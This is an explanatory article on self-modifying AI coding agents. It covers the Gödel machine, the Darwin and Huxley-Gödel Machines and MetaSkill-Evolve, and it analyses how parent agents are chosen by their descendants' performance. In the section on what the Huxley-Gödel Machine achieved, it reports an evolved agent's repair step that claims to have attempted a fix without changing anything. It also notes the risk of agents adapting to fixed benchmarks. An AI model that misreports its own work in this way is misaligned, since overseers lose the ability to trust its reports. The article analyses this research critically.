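# Selecting self-modifying AI agents for their ability to improve themselves

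## How a self-modifying agent system works

A self-modifying AI agent is a program, built around a large language model, that can edit its own source code. On its own, it cannot reliably tell a good edit from a bad one, so researchers run it inside a larger system that tests each edited version and builds further versions from the ones it keeps. The idea is much older than large language models. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces it through I. J. Good's 1966 speculation about machines that design more capable machines and Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 work on programs that generate and evaluate modified descendants of themselves. Early systems had to search through assembly-like code or raw network weights. Language models shrank that search because they can read a program, reason about its faults in words and write a plausible repair.

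Most of these systems keep the versions of the agent that solve a set of tasks best. Some also favour versions that are good at producing better successors. This is a different skill, and a version can have one without the other.

### The parts, and one pass of the loop

Ren and colleagues describe an agent as a foundation model joined to a scaffold. The foundation model is the large trained network that produces text. The scaffold, also called the harness, consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control logic that decides what happens next. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) likewise counts a model as an agent when it runs in a loop with tools and memory, but not when it answers a single query. Self-modifying systems usually leave the model's weights frozen and rewrite the scaffold, which is a folder of ordinary text files that are easy to change and restore.

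Each pass of the loop starts with the archive, a stored collection of agent versions and their test scores. The outer loop, a program that people wrote and that the agents usually cannot edit, draws one version from the archive as the parent. The improver is the part of the system that proposes and makes changes. It reads the parent's code and the records of its failures, chooses a change, and edits a copy of the code, which becomes the child. For example, if the records show that the parent overwrites a whole file to change one line and damages the rest, the improver might write a new tool that replaces a single passage of text.

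The outer loop then passes the child to the evaluator, which in coding systems is a set of programming problems with automatic tests. The child's task agent, the part that solves tasks, attempts the problems. If the child still works, the outer loop stores it with its score, and it may become a parent in a later pass.

The improver and the task agent can be separate programs or a single program that does both jobs. The evaluator matters more than its modest place in the loop suggests because, as Chen and colleagues point out, only an evaluator defines what "better" means in such a system.

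### The Gödel machine: rewriting only on proof

Before language models, the best-known design for a self-rewriting program was the one in *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003). The program can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it finds a mathematical proof that the rewrite is worth making. Later systems rely on tests instead of proofs.

The machine runs two programs side by side. One is a problem solver, which may be quite poor. The other is a proof searcher. It works from axioms that describe how each hardware instruction changes the machine's state, what rewards and costs follow, what the builders know about the environment, and the machine's own initial code. The axioms also define a utility function, typically expected future reward:

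$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

Here *s* is the machine's state, *Env* the state of the environment, *r(τ)* the reward at time step *τ*, *t* the present and *T* the end of the machine's life. The expectation is over *μ*, a distribution of ways the environment might respond. The proof searcher generates candidate rewrites and proofs about them, looking for a proof that running a rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is. When it finds one, the machine runs that rewrite, which may replace all of the code, including the proof searcher.

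The utility of leaving the code as it is includes any better rewrites the machine might find later, because an unchanged machine would go on searching. A proof that switching now is better is therefore also a proof that switching now is better than waiting for any alternative the searcher would have produced. Schmidhuber calls this global optimality, and it holds relative to the axioms, assuming they are consistent. Utility also accounts for the machine's ability to improve itself, since a rewrite that cripples the proof searcher lowers the expected reward from every later rewrite. The Gödel machine therefore needs no separate score for that ability.

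The proofs can be hard to get. Gödel showed that any sufficiently rich and consistent axiom system leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must ignore improvements whose value it cannot prove, as well as those whose proofs it cannot finish in the time available. Schmidhuber thought this tolerable because human designers face the same limits and some useful proofs are short. For instance, it may be easy to prove that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the brief time needed to edit it, without calculating the exact utilities.

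Even a modest proof that a change will help is out of reach for an agent built on a language model. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a seemingly useful tool, such as one that runs tests. The tool's effect depends on the model's training and on the task, and nobody has axioms from which to derive it. A tool that suits one setup may confuse the model in another.

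Computability theory adds a more general obstacle. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved that no automatic gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. Their proof constructs a spoiler, a candidate program that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so either verdict is wrong. This result doesn't rule out the Gödel machine, which accepts only the improvements it can prove and forgoes the rest.

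Practical systems instead use a gate that runs a finite list of candidates for a limited time on a limited test. Such a gate can identify improvements without error as measured by that test, but it can't guarantee improvement on the true objective. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which the test score rises at every step while the true score falls. The chain is artificial, so it doesn't show how often this would happen in practice.

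In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) propose an intermediate approach that requires a statistical certificate of improvement for each modification and sets an allowance for mistakes over the whole run. They tested it in controlled numerical and synthetic experiments.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps the Gödel machine's self-reference but replaces its theorems with benchmark results. It starts from one deliberately simple coding agent, which has a frozen model and two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing files. The agent may change anything in its own Python codebase, including its prompts, tools and working procedure, but not the outer loop that picks the parent agents and maintains the archive.

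In each iteration, the outer loop selects parent agents at random, favoring those with high scores and few children. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task the parent failed. It follows a fixed prompt to propose one general improvement and writes it as a GitHub issue, the kind of request users file against a software project. The parent then receives the issue as an ordinary programming task on its own code.

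The system tests each child in stages because full evaluations are expensive. It first uses ten tasks to check whether the child can still edit a codebase, and discards any child that cannot, since that child can no longer modify itself either. Stronger children get 50 more tasks. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of issues from real Python projects, a child that solves over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranks among the archive's top two gets another 140. A child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit a codebase, even if it does not outperform its parent.

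After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. Zhang and colleagues also ran the system on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in languages such as C++, Rust and Python, where the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the subset of tasks used in the run and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark.

The 38.0% figure is a development score, which the system used in deciding which versions to favour, and the best of many noisy scores tends to overstate the winner's ability. The 30.7% figure is more trustworthy because it comes from the full benchmark, most of which played no part in the run. The SWE-bench result is also a development score, but it has no corresponding figure from mostly unused tasks. The diagnosing model also saw SWE-bench's private tests for the failed task, though Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs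 and the agents' modifications and found no sign of memorised answers. Testing agents on a benchmark they did not evolve on gives better evidence of a general gain. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about double the starting agent's 14.2%.

The changes were ones a competent engineer might try. The first agent's editing tool could only display or overwrite entire files, while later versions can view selected lines and replace a specific string. Later agents also make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one. Finding these changes on SWE-bench took about two weeks and $22,000.

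### Scaffold gains on older models

The models behind these results are old. The SWE-bench agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, and the Polyglot agents used o3-mini during testing. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loop with a newer model, in which an edit can draw on several of an agent's past attempts or on another lineage's attempt at the same task. Changing only the scaffold raised the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3%, and the same scaffold reached 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

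Other systems have made similar gains. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists the Self-Improving Coding Agent as rising from 17% to 53% on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified, and the Mendel Gödel Machine as scoring 78.3% on a 60-task subset. The systems use different models and subsets, so these figures can't be used to rank the methods. Each run can show only how much one scaffold improved the score of one frozen model.

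How much an evolved scaffold helps depends heavily on the model inside it. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the scaffold that had evolved on SWE-bench, it solved 59.5% of the tasks, against 19.0% in the original scaffold. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the scaffold that had evolved on Polyglot scored 33.3% on the full benchmark, only slightly above the original scaffold's 32.0%. The evolved scaffold scored 30.7% with o3-mini, so on this benchmark changing the model raised the score slightly more than 80 iterations of rewriting did.

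Two later papers suggest that a model can be too weak or too strong to benefit much from a better scaffold. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) reports that the frozen model limits how much rewriting the scaffold can help, and that one self-designed improvement process outperformed its rivals with a strong model but did worse than them with a medium one. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports 72 runs in which AI models built scaffolds for other, typically weaker, models. Every run raised the score, but stronger target models had less room to improve and more correct behaviour that a scaffold could break.

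### Does better coding mean better self-modification?

The Darwin Gödel Machine selects agents for their coding ability and never directly scores how well they modify agents. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that an agent that codes better will also modify itself better, because modifying a codebase is a coding task. This assumption takes the place of the Gödel machine's utility function, which included the value of future rewrites.

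Some of the evidence suggests that the improver got better as the full system ran. In a comparison run, the original agent made every modification, so the improver never changed. The best agent from that run scored 39.0% on SWE-bench and 28.0% on the Polyglot subset, against 50.0% and 38.0% for the full system. The full system also produced working children more often, with 51.3% able to edit code on SWE-bench, against 32.5% in the comparison run. But the comparison run still gained 19 percentage points on SWE-bench, against 30 for the full system, so a better improver can account for only part of the gain.

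Even within coding, though, skill at solving tasks only loosely matches skill at improving an agent. Improving an agent requires working out why it fails and then writing the repair. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses o1 with a fixed prompt for the diagnosis, so selection can act only on the repair. In the Polyglot run, agents used o3-mini when tested but Claude 3.5 Sonnet when modifying themselves, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained barely a point from the evolved scaffold. The improver had therefore hardly become a better coder, as measured by Polyglot. It may have got better at something Polyglot does not measure, or its advantage over the fixed improver may be partly due to chance.

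The assumption is much weaker outside coding. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of poetry, where an agent that gets better at writing poems does not necessarily get better at editing its own code. The same would be true of judging poems, because a better ear for metre doesn't help an agent find the bug that makes a program lose its memory file. Selecting agents for how well they judge poems may therefore leave them no better at improving themselves.

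The same paper tested the original Darwin Gödel Machine on two tasks of this kind, predicting whether a conference accepted a research paper and designing reward functions for a simulated robot. Its median test score was 0.0 on both. These scores somewhat overstate the system's weakness, because the starting agent scored nothing on paper review for giving answers in the wrong format, and the fixed diagnosis prompt was written to improve coding, whatever the task. The system could not change that prompt itself, but after the researchers rewrote it by hand for the new tasks, the system reached 0.590 on paper review and 0.348 on reward design.

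### Fixed and changing improvers

In the comparison run, the original agent *g₀* writes every child, *child = g₀.modify(parent)*. The task agents may get steadily better, but the agent that edits them stays the same. In the full system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, the parent writes its own child, *child = parent.modify(parent)*, so a better editing tool or working procedure also affects later edits. *Hyperagents* also makes the fixed instruction step editable.

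A system can change its improver without selecting for the ability to improve. If the outer loop favours parents with high task scores, a better improver spreads only when it or its descendants also do well on the tasks. Meta-level selection favours versions for how well they produce improved successors, not only for their own task scores. Suppose one agent solves 45% of its tasks and has children that do no better, while another solves 40% and regularly has children that solve 50%. Ranking by task score puts the first agent ahead, while ranking by improvement ability puts the second ahead.

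## Choosing parents by how well their descendants do

An agent that solves 40% of its tasks can be a better parent than one that solves 45%. Finding out which is better requires building and testing their descendants, which takes time and money. A system that selects parents this way needs a rule for how long to wait before judging an ancestor. It also needs a rule for whether to judge the ancestor by its descendants' scores or by how much they improved on its own.

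### The success-story algorithm

*Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes an early approach. Its learning program can change its own policy, the probabilities with which it picks each action. The program earns rewards over a single continuous run. The success-story algorithm undoes a change unless the long-run rate of reward has been higher since that change.

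Before each change, the program saves the old settings on a stack, a store from which it takes the newest entry first. From time to time it stops to check its record. Let *R(t)* be the total reward it has earned by time *t*. Let *t′* be the latest checkpoint still on the stack and *t″* the one before it, or zero if there is none. The changes that came after *t′* stand only if

$$\frac{R(t)-R(t')}{t-t'} > \frac{R(t)-R(t'')}{t-t''}$$

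If the test fails, the program restores the settings it had at *t′*, removes that checkpoint and tests the next older one in the same way. The checkpoints that survive, *t₁* to *tₙ*, therefore mark a rising series of reward rates, all measured up to the present:

$$\frac{R(t)}{t} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_1)}{t-t_1} < \dots < \frac{R(t)-R(t_n)}{t-t_n}$$

Suppose a program changes its policy at hour 10, when it has earned 10 points, and again at hour 20, when it has earned 30. By hour 40 it has earned 58. It has averaged 1.4 points an hour since the second change and 1.6 since the first, so it undoes the second change. It keeps the first because 1.6 is higher than its lifetime average of 1.45.

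The rate since the first change covers all the reward the program has earned since then, including reward that came after later changes. A change that earns nothing by itself can therefore survive if it makes later changes better. The elapsed time includes time spent on learning, so a learning method that finds good changes very slowly lowers the rate.

In one experiment, the program searched for short sequences of instructions that would steer an agent through a maze to goals of increasing difficulty. Each success raised the probability of the instructions that had worked. After the fifth goal, the probabilities fitted that goal's shortest solution so closely that a solution for the sixth became harder to find. When too little new reward came in over time, the algorithm undid the latest changes, and the search for the sixth goal sped up. When the program kept what it had learned from one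 set of goals to the next, the algorithm cut the total search from 1.82 million steps to 873,000. With the algorithm, 63 changes remained, compared with 996 without it.

In a further experiment, the instructions for self-modification were part of the policy, so the program could change how it changed itself. Only about 200 of its roughly 500,000 self-modifications were still in effect at the end.

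The algorithm has to judge each change from a single history. A useless change made just before the tasks get easier will look good, and the program can't rerun the same period without the change to check. Schmidhuber and colleagues also don't guarantee that the algorithm finds the best policy, or give any figure for how fast it improves. If reward keeps falling whatever the program does, the algorithm has no successful changes to preserve.

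In *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm* (2011), Schmidhuber called the algorithm "a very simple but general method waiting to be re-discovered". He later co-wrote the paper that applied a similar idea to coding agents. An outer loop can keep the old version of a coding agent alongside the new one, run both on the same tasks and reset the test environment between runs.

### Global and clade metaproductivity

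*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) treats self-modification as the growth of a tree. The starting agent is the root, and each new agent is a child of the agent that wrote it. At each step, the outer loop either has one agent write a child or runs one agent on one more task. When the budget runs out, the loop returns a single agent.

Metaproductivity is an agent's capacity to give rise to better agents later on. The broader of the paper's two definitions, global metaproductivity, is

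$$\mathrm{GMP}_\pi(\mathcal{T}, a) = E_{\mathcal{T}_B \sim p_\pi(\cdot \mid \mathcal{T}, a)}\left[U\left(\arg\max_{a' \in \mathcal{T}_B} \mathrm{Score}_\pi(a')\right)\right]$$

Here *𝒯* is the tree so far, *a* is the agent that writes the next child, and *π* is the outer loop's rules for making choices. *𝒯_B* is the tree when the budget runs out, *Score* is the measure the loop uses to pick the final agent, and *U* is the share of tasks the final agent solves. The formula gives the average value of *U* if *a* writes a child now and the loop then follows *π* until the budget runs out.

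The aim of the search is to maximise this quantity, but that quantity is too broad to estimate for one agent because the agent returned does not have to descend from *a*. Wang and colleagues noted in the paper's 2025 preprint that a self-modification can even improve the prospects of the agent's own parent by adding new information.

Clade metaproductivity narrows the question to one family. A clade is an agent together with all its descendants, a term the paper takes from the biologist Julian Huxley. The definition is the same except that the final choice runs only over the clade of *a*, written *C(𝒯_B, a)*:

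$$\mathrm{CMP}_\pi(\mathcal{T}, a) = E_{\mathcal{T}_B \sim p_\pi(\cdot \mid \mathcal{T}, a)}\left[U\left(\arg\max_{a' \in C(\mathcal{T}_B, a)} \mathrm{Score}_\pi(a')\right)\right]$$

An agent's clade metaproductivity depends on the rules of the search and the remaining budget, so it is not a fixed property of the agent. For example, an agent that needs five generations to produce strong descendants is worth developing early in a run, but not near the end, when the remaining budget can't cover those generations.

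### Estimating it from test results

Nobody can compute these expectations, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine uses the results it already has. It adds up every test that any member of the clade has taken and works out the share of passes:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a) = \frac{n^C_{\text{success}}(a)}{n^C_{\text{success}}(a) + n^C_{\text{failure}}(a)}$$

Take two agents that have each attempted ten tasks, and whose two children have each done the same.

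| Agent | Own passes | Children's passes | Passes in the clade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 10 | 5 and 4 | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| B | 4 of 10 | 7 and 8 | 19 of 30 (63%) |

A greedy rule, which compares the agents' own scores, prefers A. The clade rule prefers B.

The two rules differ less than they seem to once the children are also candidates. An agent with no children is the only member of its clade, so its clade score equals its own score. B's better child therefore has a clade score of 80%, and both rules would favour it over the other five agents. The rules score an agent differently only if its descendants have been tested. The clade rule mainly stops the search from returning to a high-scoring agent whose children score poorly, and lets it keep choosing an agent with a modest score whose children do well.

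The estimate also averages over the agents a family has produced so far, whereas clade metaproductivity concerns the best agent the family will eventually produce. To narrow this gap, the outer loop runs more tests on agents that are doing well, which gives them more weight in the average. For example, if one agent has passed 20 of 25 tests and its sibling 1 of 5, the pooled score is 70%, while the plain average of their two scores is 50%.

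### Choosing whom to modify, and when

Always picking the highest estimate would be a mistake when the estimates rest on a few dozen tests. The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing between uncertain options. It gives each agent a probability distribution over its possible true clade scores, draws one number at random from each distribution, and modifies the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is

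$$\mathrm{Beta}\left(\tau\,(1+n^C_{\text{success}}),\; \tau\,(1+n^C_{\text{failure}})\right)$$

A beta distribution is a curve over the values from 0 to 1, and it narrows as the counts grow. With *τ* equal to 1, the curves for A and B centre on 50% and 62.5% and overlap considerably, so B gets the higher draw about 85% of the time. *τ* is the total budget divided by the remaining budget, so it rises during the run and narrows the curves. This shifts the search from exploring different parents towards choosing those with the best records. With the same records, B would get the higher draw about 93% of the time once half the budget was gone, and nearly always once nine-tenths was gone.

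A similar draw decides which agent takes the next test, but it uses each agent's own passes and failures instead of its clade's.

The outer loop must also decide whether to create an agent or test an existing one. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent alternate: they make a child, then immediately give it a batch of tests. A child that fails nine tasks in a row goes on using up tests while a more promising older agent waits. The Huxley-Gödel Machine runs one test at a time and creates a new agent only when

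$$N^{\alpha} \geq |\mathcal{T}|$$

where *N* is the number of tests so far, *|𝒯|* the number of agents, and *α* is 0.6 in the experiments. The rule comes from work on gambling problems with an unlimited supply of slot machines, where a player must choose between learning more about a known machine and trying a new one. It allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and about 55 after 800.

That works out at fewer than 15 tests per agent, so early luck matters. Wang and colleagues report that some of this luck arises because they run many tests in parallel and easy tasks finish first, so a new agent's early results come mostly from easy tasks. Many agents passed their first ten tests. This bias had nearly disappeared once an agent had more than 50 results, but 800 tests in all are only enough to give 16 agents 50 each.

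### The link to the Gödel machine

The paper's Theorem 1 connects clade metaproductivity to Schmidhuber's proof-based Gödel machine. It states that access to the true clade metaproductivity of every agent is enough to implement a Gödel machine, under four assumptions:

- Only the final agent matters, and no reward arrives before the end.
- An agent's utility is its performance on the evaluation tasks, and trials are repeatable: the expected result on a task doesn't depend on when the agent attempts it or on what happened earlier.
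- Searching for proofs uses none of the budget.
- Each self-modification costs exactly one unit of budget.

The formal version also assumes that the budget is finite and known, and that the machine has a complete set of axioms with full knowledge of the utility function. Under these conditions, proofs use no resources and every real improvement can be proved to be one, which removes most of the original machine's difficulties.

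The proof starts by describing the Gödel machine as a series of choices between two agents, a parent and its child. If the machine accepts the child, the child becomes the next parent; otherwise, the parent stays. The chosen agent then writes a new child, and the budget falls by one. At the end, the machine returns one of the last two agents.

The Gödel machine can never go back to an agent it has passed over, so the final agent must come from the clade of the agent it chooses now. The expected utility of the final agent, given that choice, is therefore the chosen agent's clade metaproductivity. In reinforcement learning this quantity is the Q-value, the expected final payoff of taking an action and then following a given policy. Picking the option with the higher Q-value at each step is optimal, and this is the choice the Gödel machine's proofs allow it to make. A machine that knows the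 clade metaproductivities can make the same choices, keeping the parent when there is a tie.

The result is modest, because anyone who knew exactly how well each option would turn out would have little trouble choosing. Wang and colleagues call the proof a simple observation. The theorem is about the true clade metaproductivity and doesn't limit the error of the estimate, which is a running average of past tests. It also describes a machine that can't revisit old agents, whereas the Huxley-Gödel Machine can modify any agent in its archive. The theorem gives a reason to want to know clade metaproductivity, but experiments have to show whether the estimate is good enough to use.

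### How well an agent's own score predicts its descendants

Wang and colleagues call the gap between an agent's test score and its capacity for later improvement the metaproductivity-performance mismatch. To measure it, they recorded the best score that any descendant of each agent had reached in each system's finished tree. They then checked how closely the score that the system uses to choose parents tracked this best descendant score. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent use the agent's own score, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine uses the clade score.

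The table gives the correlations, where 1 means a perfect increasing linear relation between the two quantities and 0 means no linear relation. The weighted figures give more weight to agents whose estimates are based on more tests.

| Guide | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score (Self-Improving Coding Agent) | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
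| Own score (Darwin Gödel Machine) | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Clade score (Huxley-Gödel Machine) | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

An agent's own score carries some information about its descendants, but not much. The clade score does better in every column, and by a wide margin in three of them. Its lead is smaller on SWE-bench without weighting, at 0.512 against 0.444 for the Self-Improving Coding Agent.

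The clade score includes the descendants whose success it should predict, which risked making the prediction circular. Wang and colleagues therefore left out the agent itself and the whole branch containing its best descendant, so the prediction for an agent comes from its other branches.

A bigger weakness is that each correlation comes from a different tree, the one its own method grew. The trees contain different agents, and a correlation depends on how widely the agents' scores vary as well as on how good the predictor is. Computing both guides on the same tree would have been fairer. Clade size may also inflate the clade score's correlation. The Huxley-Gödel Machine creates more descendants in families with high clade scores, and the best of twenty noisy results will usually beat the best of three even if the agents are equally good. Finally, the analysis uses the completed tree, so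 some of the tests behind a prediction may have been run after the success it predicts.

Other systems also show signs that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how well its descendants will do. This matters because several later designs, including *Hyperagents*, still choose parents by their own scores. In *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026), language-model agents devise algorithms for training other language models, keeping three parents in each round. In 11 of 21 rounds, the parent that led to the strongest descendant did not have the highest score at the time. In 26 of 50 pairs of parents from the same round, the lower-scoring parent went on to have the better descendant, which is about what chance would give. These counts were made in retrospect and cover only parents that the system had already chosen.

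*Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled test in which the same editing process produced three children from each agent in four pools of four. The highest scorer's children did not show the largest average gain in any of the pools. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if every parent had an equal chance of coming first, the top scorer would fail to do so in all four pools about 32% of the time. A top scorer also has less room to improve and often ranks first partly through luck on the test, so its children will tend to show smaller gains anyway.

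Both studies also test how well parents serve as starting points for further changes. In the first, the parents are training algorithms, which don't write their own successors. In the second, a single fixed process made every edit. Neither study can therefore show that high-scoring agents are bad at improving themselves.

### What the Huxley-Gödel Machine achieved

All three systems began with the same agent and were allowed 800 tests. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked part of SWE-bench, the starting agent solved 40.0%. The Self-Improving Coding Agent reached 50.0%, the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 56.7%. On Polyglot, the starting agent solved 20.3%, and the three systems reached 25.4%, 27.1% and 30.5%, in the same order.

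The lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is small. It is 34 solved tasks against 32 out of 60 on SWE-bench, and the Polyglot percentages correspond to 18 against 16 out of 59. *Beneath the Surface* ran agents on the same 89 or 97 tasks eight times, and the standard deviation of an agent's score across runs was 1.7 to 4.8 points. The SWE-bench gap of 3.3 points, on only 60 tasks, could therefore easily be chance. These are also development scores. The Self-Improving Coding Agent was at a further disadvantage on SWE-bench because its queries outgrew the model's context window, which caused repeated errors after 360 tests.

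The saving in computing time is much larger. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 CPU-hours on SWE-bench against 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and 347 against 2,385 on Polyglot. But Wang, Piękos and colleagues compared whole systems, and theirs differs from the others in choosing parents by clade, testing agents one task at a time, and running modifications and tests in parallel. Parallel running alone could account for much of the time saved, and better use of the tests could account for some of the higher score. A version with the same schedule but greedy parent selection would have shown how much the clade scores add.

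A longer run gives better evidence that the search finds real improvements. Using 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the system raised the score of an agent running on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, from 53.2% to 61.4%. The researchers then tested the improved agent on 207 unseen tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a related benchmark, leaving out every task that also appears in SWE-bench Verified. It solved 40.1% of them, 11 more tasks than the starting agent, which solved 34.8%.

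The paper's title claims "human-level" agent design based on a comparison with SWE-agent, a leading scaffold that people designed. With the same model, SWE-agent solved 39.6% of the unseen tasks, one task fewer than the evolved agent. With the larger GPT-5, the evolved agent solved 48.8%, one task more than SWE-agent running on Claude 4 Sonnet, the best leaderboard entry at the time. The evolved agent therefore matched SWE-agent, but the comparison doesn't show whether the choice of parents helped, because no other self-modifying system had a run of the same length.

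It is also unclear whether the agents became better at improving themselves. Wang, Piękos and colleagues highlight one edit that they interpret as making an agent modify itself several times for each instruction. But the code they print adds a step for repairing errors after a failed test. That step writes messages such as "Would attempt to install Python module" and then reports that it attempted a repair, without changing anything.

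The later Mendel Gödel Machine, by Liu and colleagues, nevertheless keeps both the clade sampling and the rule for creating agents.

### MetaSkill-Evolve: gain per child

The clade score rates an ancestor by how well its family performs. *MetaSkill-Evolve* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, July 2026) instead rates an agent by how much its children improve on it.

The system rewrites skills, which are text files of instructions that an agent consults while it works. Each version has a task skill *s* for solving the tasks and a meta-skill *m* for improving the task skill. The meta-skill consists of five files, one for each step of an edit: diagnosing a failure, retrieving useful past edits, deciding how many children to make, proposing a change and writing it. Together these files act as the improver, which can differ between lineages.

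The paper defines meta-productivity as the average gain per child over *K* children:

$$P(m \mid s) = E\left[\frac{U(s_1)+\dots+U(s_K)}{K}\right] - U(s)$$

where *U* is the accuracy of a task skill, *s* is the parent's task skill, and *s₁* to *s_K* are its children's. The system estimates this from the children it has tested, and enters zero for a version that has none. To choose parents, it ranks each version *v* by a frontier score:

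$$U_v + 0.5\,\hat{P}_v + 0.25\,N_v, \qquad N_v = \frac{1}{1+\text{times selected}}$$

The first term favours accurate versions, the second favours versions whose children improve on them, and the third favours versions that the system has seldom picked. Only a child that beats its parent on a validation batch can become a parent.

With these weights, the gain term has little effect. A version has no measured gain until the system has selected it and produced its children, and that first selection cuts its third term from 0.25 to 0.125. The version would need an average gain of 25 percentage points to make up that loss through the gain term. If its best child is more accurate than it is, that child also has a full third term until the system selects it, so the unselected child always outranks a parent that has been selected once. The gain term can decide some choices between versions that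 the system has already selected, but a standard run lasts only five iterations.

The system also uses average gain to guide rewrites of the meta-skill. A fast loop rewrites the task skill in every iteration, and a slow loop rewrites the meta-skill in every second one. The slow loop formats the average gain of the latest descendants, along with the diagnoses and outcomes behind it, like the record of a failed task. The same five-step procedure then repairs the meta-skill by rewriting all five files. The system doesn't test the new files before the next children inherit them, so a bad rewrite shows up only when later generations are weak. In a five-iteration run with rewrites after the second and fourth iterations, at most three iterations can use a rewritten meta-skill.

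The experiments used one frozen model, Google's Gemma-4 31B. Their results come from held-out tests, which is an advantage over the development scores above.

| Version | OfficeQA | SealQA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 31.78% | 29.17% | 92.31% |
| Fixed, hand-written skill | 36.09% | 29.41% | 90.38% |
| Fast loop only | 48.94% | 37.21% | 92.31% |
| Full system | 55.32% | 45.26% | 94.23% |

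OfficeQA and SealQA are question-answering benchmarks, and ALFWorld tests an agent on household tasks in a text-based simulation. The full system's lead over the fast-loop version is equivalent to one episode out of 52 on ALFWorld, but is larger on OfficeQA and SealQA, at 6.4 and 8.1 points. These leads don't isolate the slow loop's effect, because the fast-loop version also made only one child per iteration and could not borrow from other lineages.

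The ablations, which each removed one part of the system, make the OfficeQA result harder to trust. The system scored 39.84% without borrowing from other lineages and 35.58% without the file that sets the number of children. Both scores are far below the 48.94% that the fast loop achieved alone. The slow loop may do harm unless every part is in place, or scores may vary a great deal between runs. A separate experiment also suggests that the result is fragile in some way. With six iterations instead of five, and three meta-skill rewrites instead of two, the full system scored 48.94% on OfficeQA, the same as the fast loop alone.

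The OfficeQA scores also seem to come from test sets of different sizes, since 55.32% matches 52 correct answers out of 94 and 31.78% matches 34 out of 107. No ablation removed only the gain term from the frontier score. *MetaSkill-Evolve* therefore offers some evidence that rewriting the improver helps, but almost none that choosing parents by gain per child does.

### When level and gain disagree

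The two measures can rank the same agents in opposite orders. Suppose agents C and D, and each of their children, attempt 50 tasks.

| Agent | Own passes | Children's passes | Clade score | Mean gain per child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 30 (60%) | 31 and 32 | 93 of 150 (62%) | 3 points |
| D | 15 (30%) | 21 and 23 | 59 of 150 (39%) | 14 points |

The clade score puts C well ahead, and gain per child puts D well ahead.

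Either could be wrong about which agent is the better improver. C's children may owe nearly all their success to inherited code, with C's own edits adding little. D may have had obvious faults that any competent editor would have fixed, in which case its gains will soon stop. Distinguishing a good improver from a good starting point requires a swap test, in which both improvers work on the same starting system.

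The confusion may not matter much if the search only has to return one strong agent. Starting from C is sensible if C's family is already far ahead and little budget remains. With a large budget, D's family could overtake C's, but only if it keeps improving faster, and two children are weak evidence that it will.

Gain per child has problems too. If an agent scores 95%, its children can gain at most five points, however good it is at improving itself. If a parent scores too low through bad luck, its children's gains look larger than they are. Averaging also penalises agents that make risky changes. An agent at 50% with children at 30%, 30% and 70% has a mean gain of about minus 7 points, yet its best child is far better than any from an agent at 50% whose three children all score 52%. When a system can discard failures, the best child should matter more than the average. Clade metaproductivity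 is defined in terms of the best descendant, but it is estimated with a pooled average, which only partly captures this.

Neither measure helps with an agent that has no tested children. In that case, the Huxley-Gödel Machine uses the agent's own score, and MetaSkill-Evolve sets the gain to zero and relies mainly on accuracy. Both searches are therefore roughly greedy at first, and information about descendants comes only from creating and testing them.

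Both measures also use a fixed standard of success. One counts passes on a set of tasks and the other counts gains on a validation batch, so "better descendants" always means descendants that do better on those tasks. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) groups lineage-based selection with other methods that use task results to guide the search, and warns that repeated optimisation against a fixed set of tests may encourage adaptation to that particular benchmark. Assessing later descendants doesn't remove this problem. Neither measure would credit an agent for edits that made its descendants' code easier to understand and repair until those descendants solved more tasks as a result.

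## What biology and evolutionary computation show about selection for evolvability

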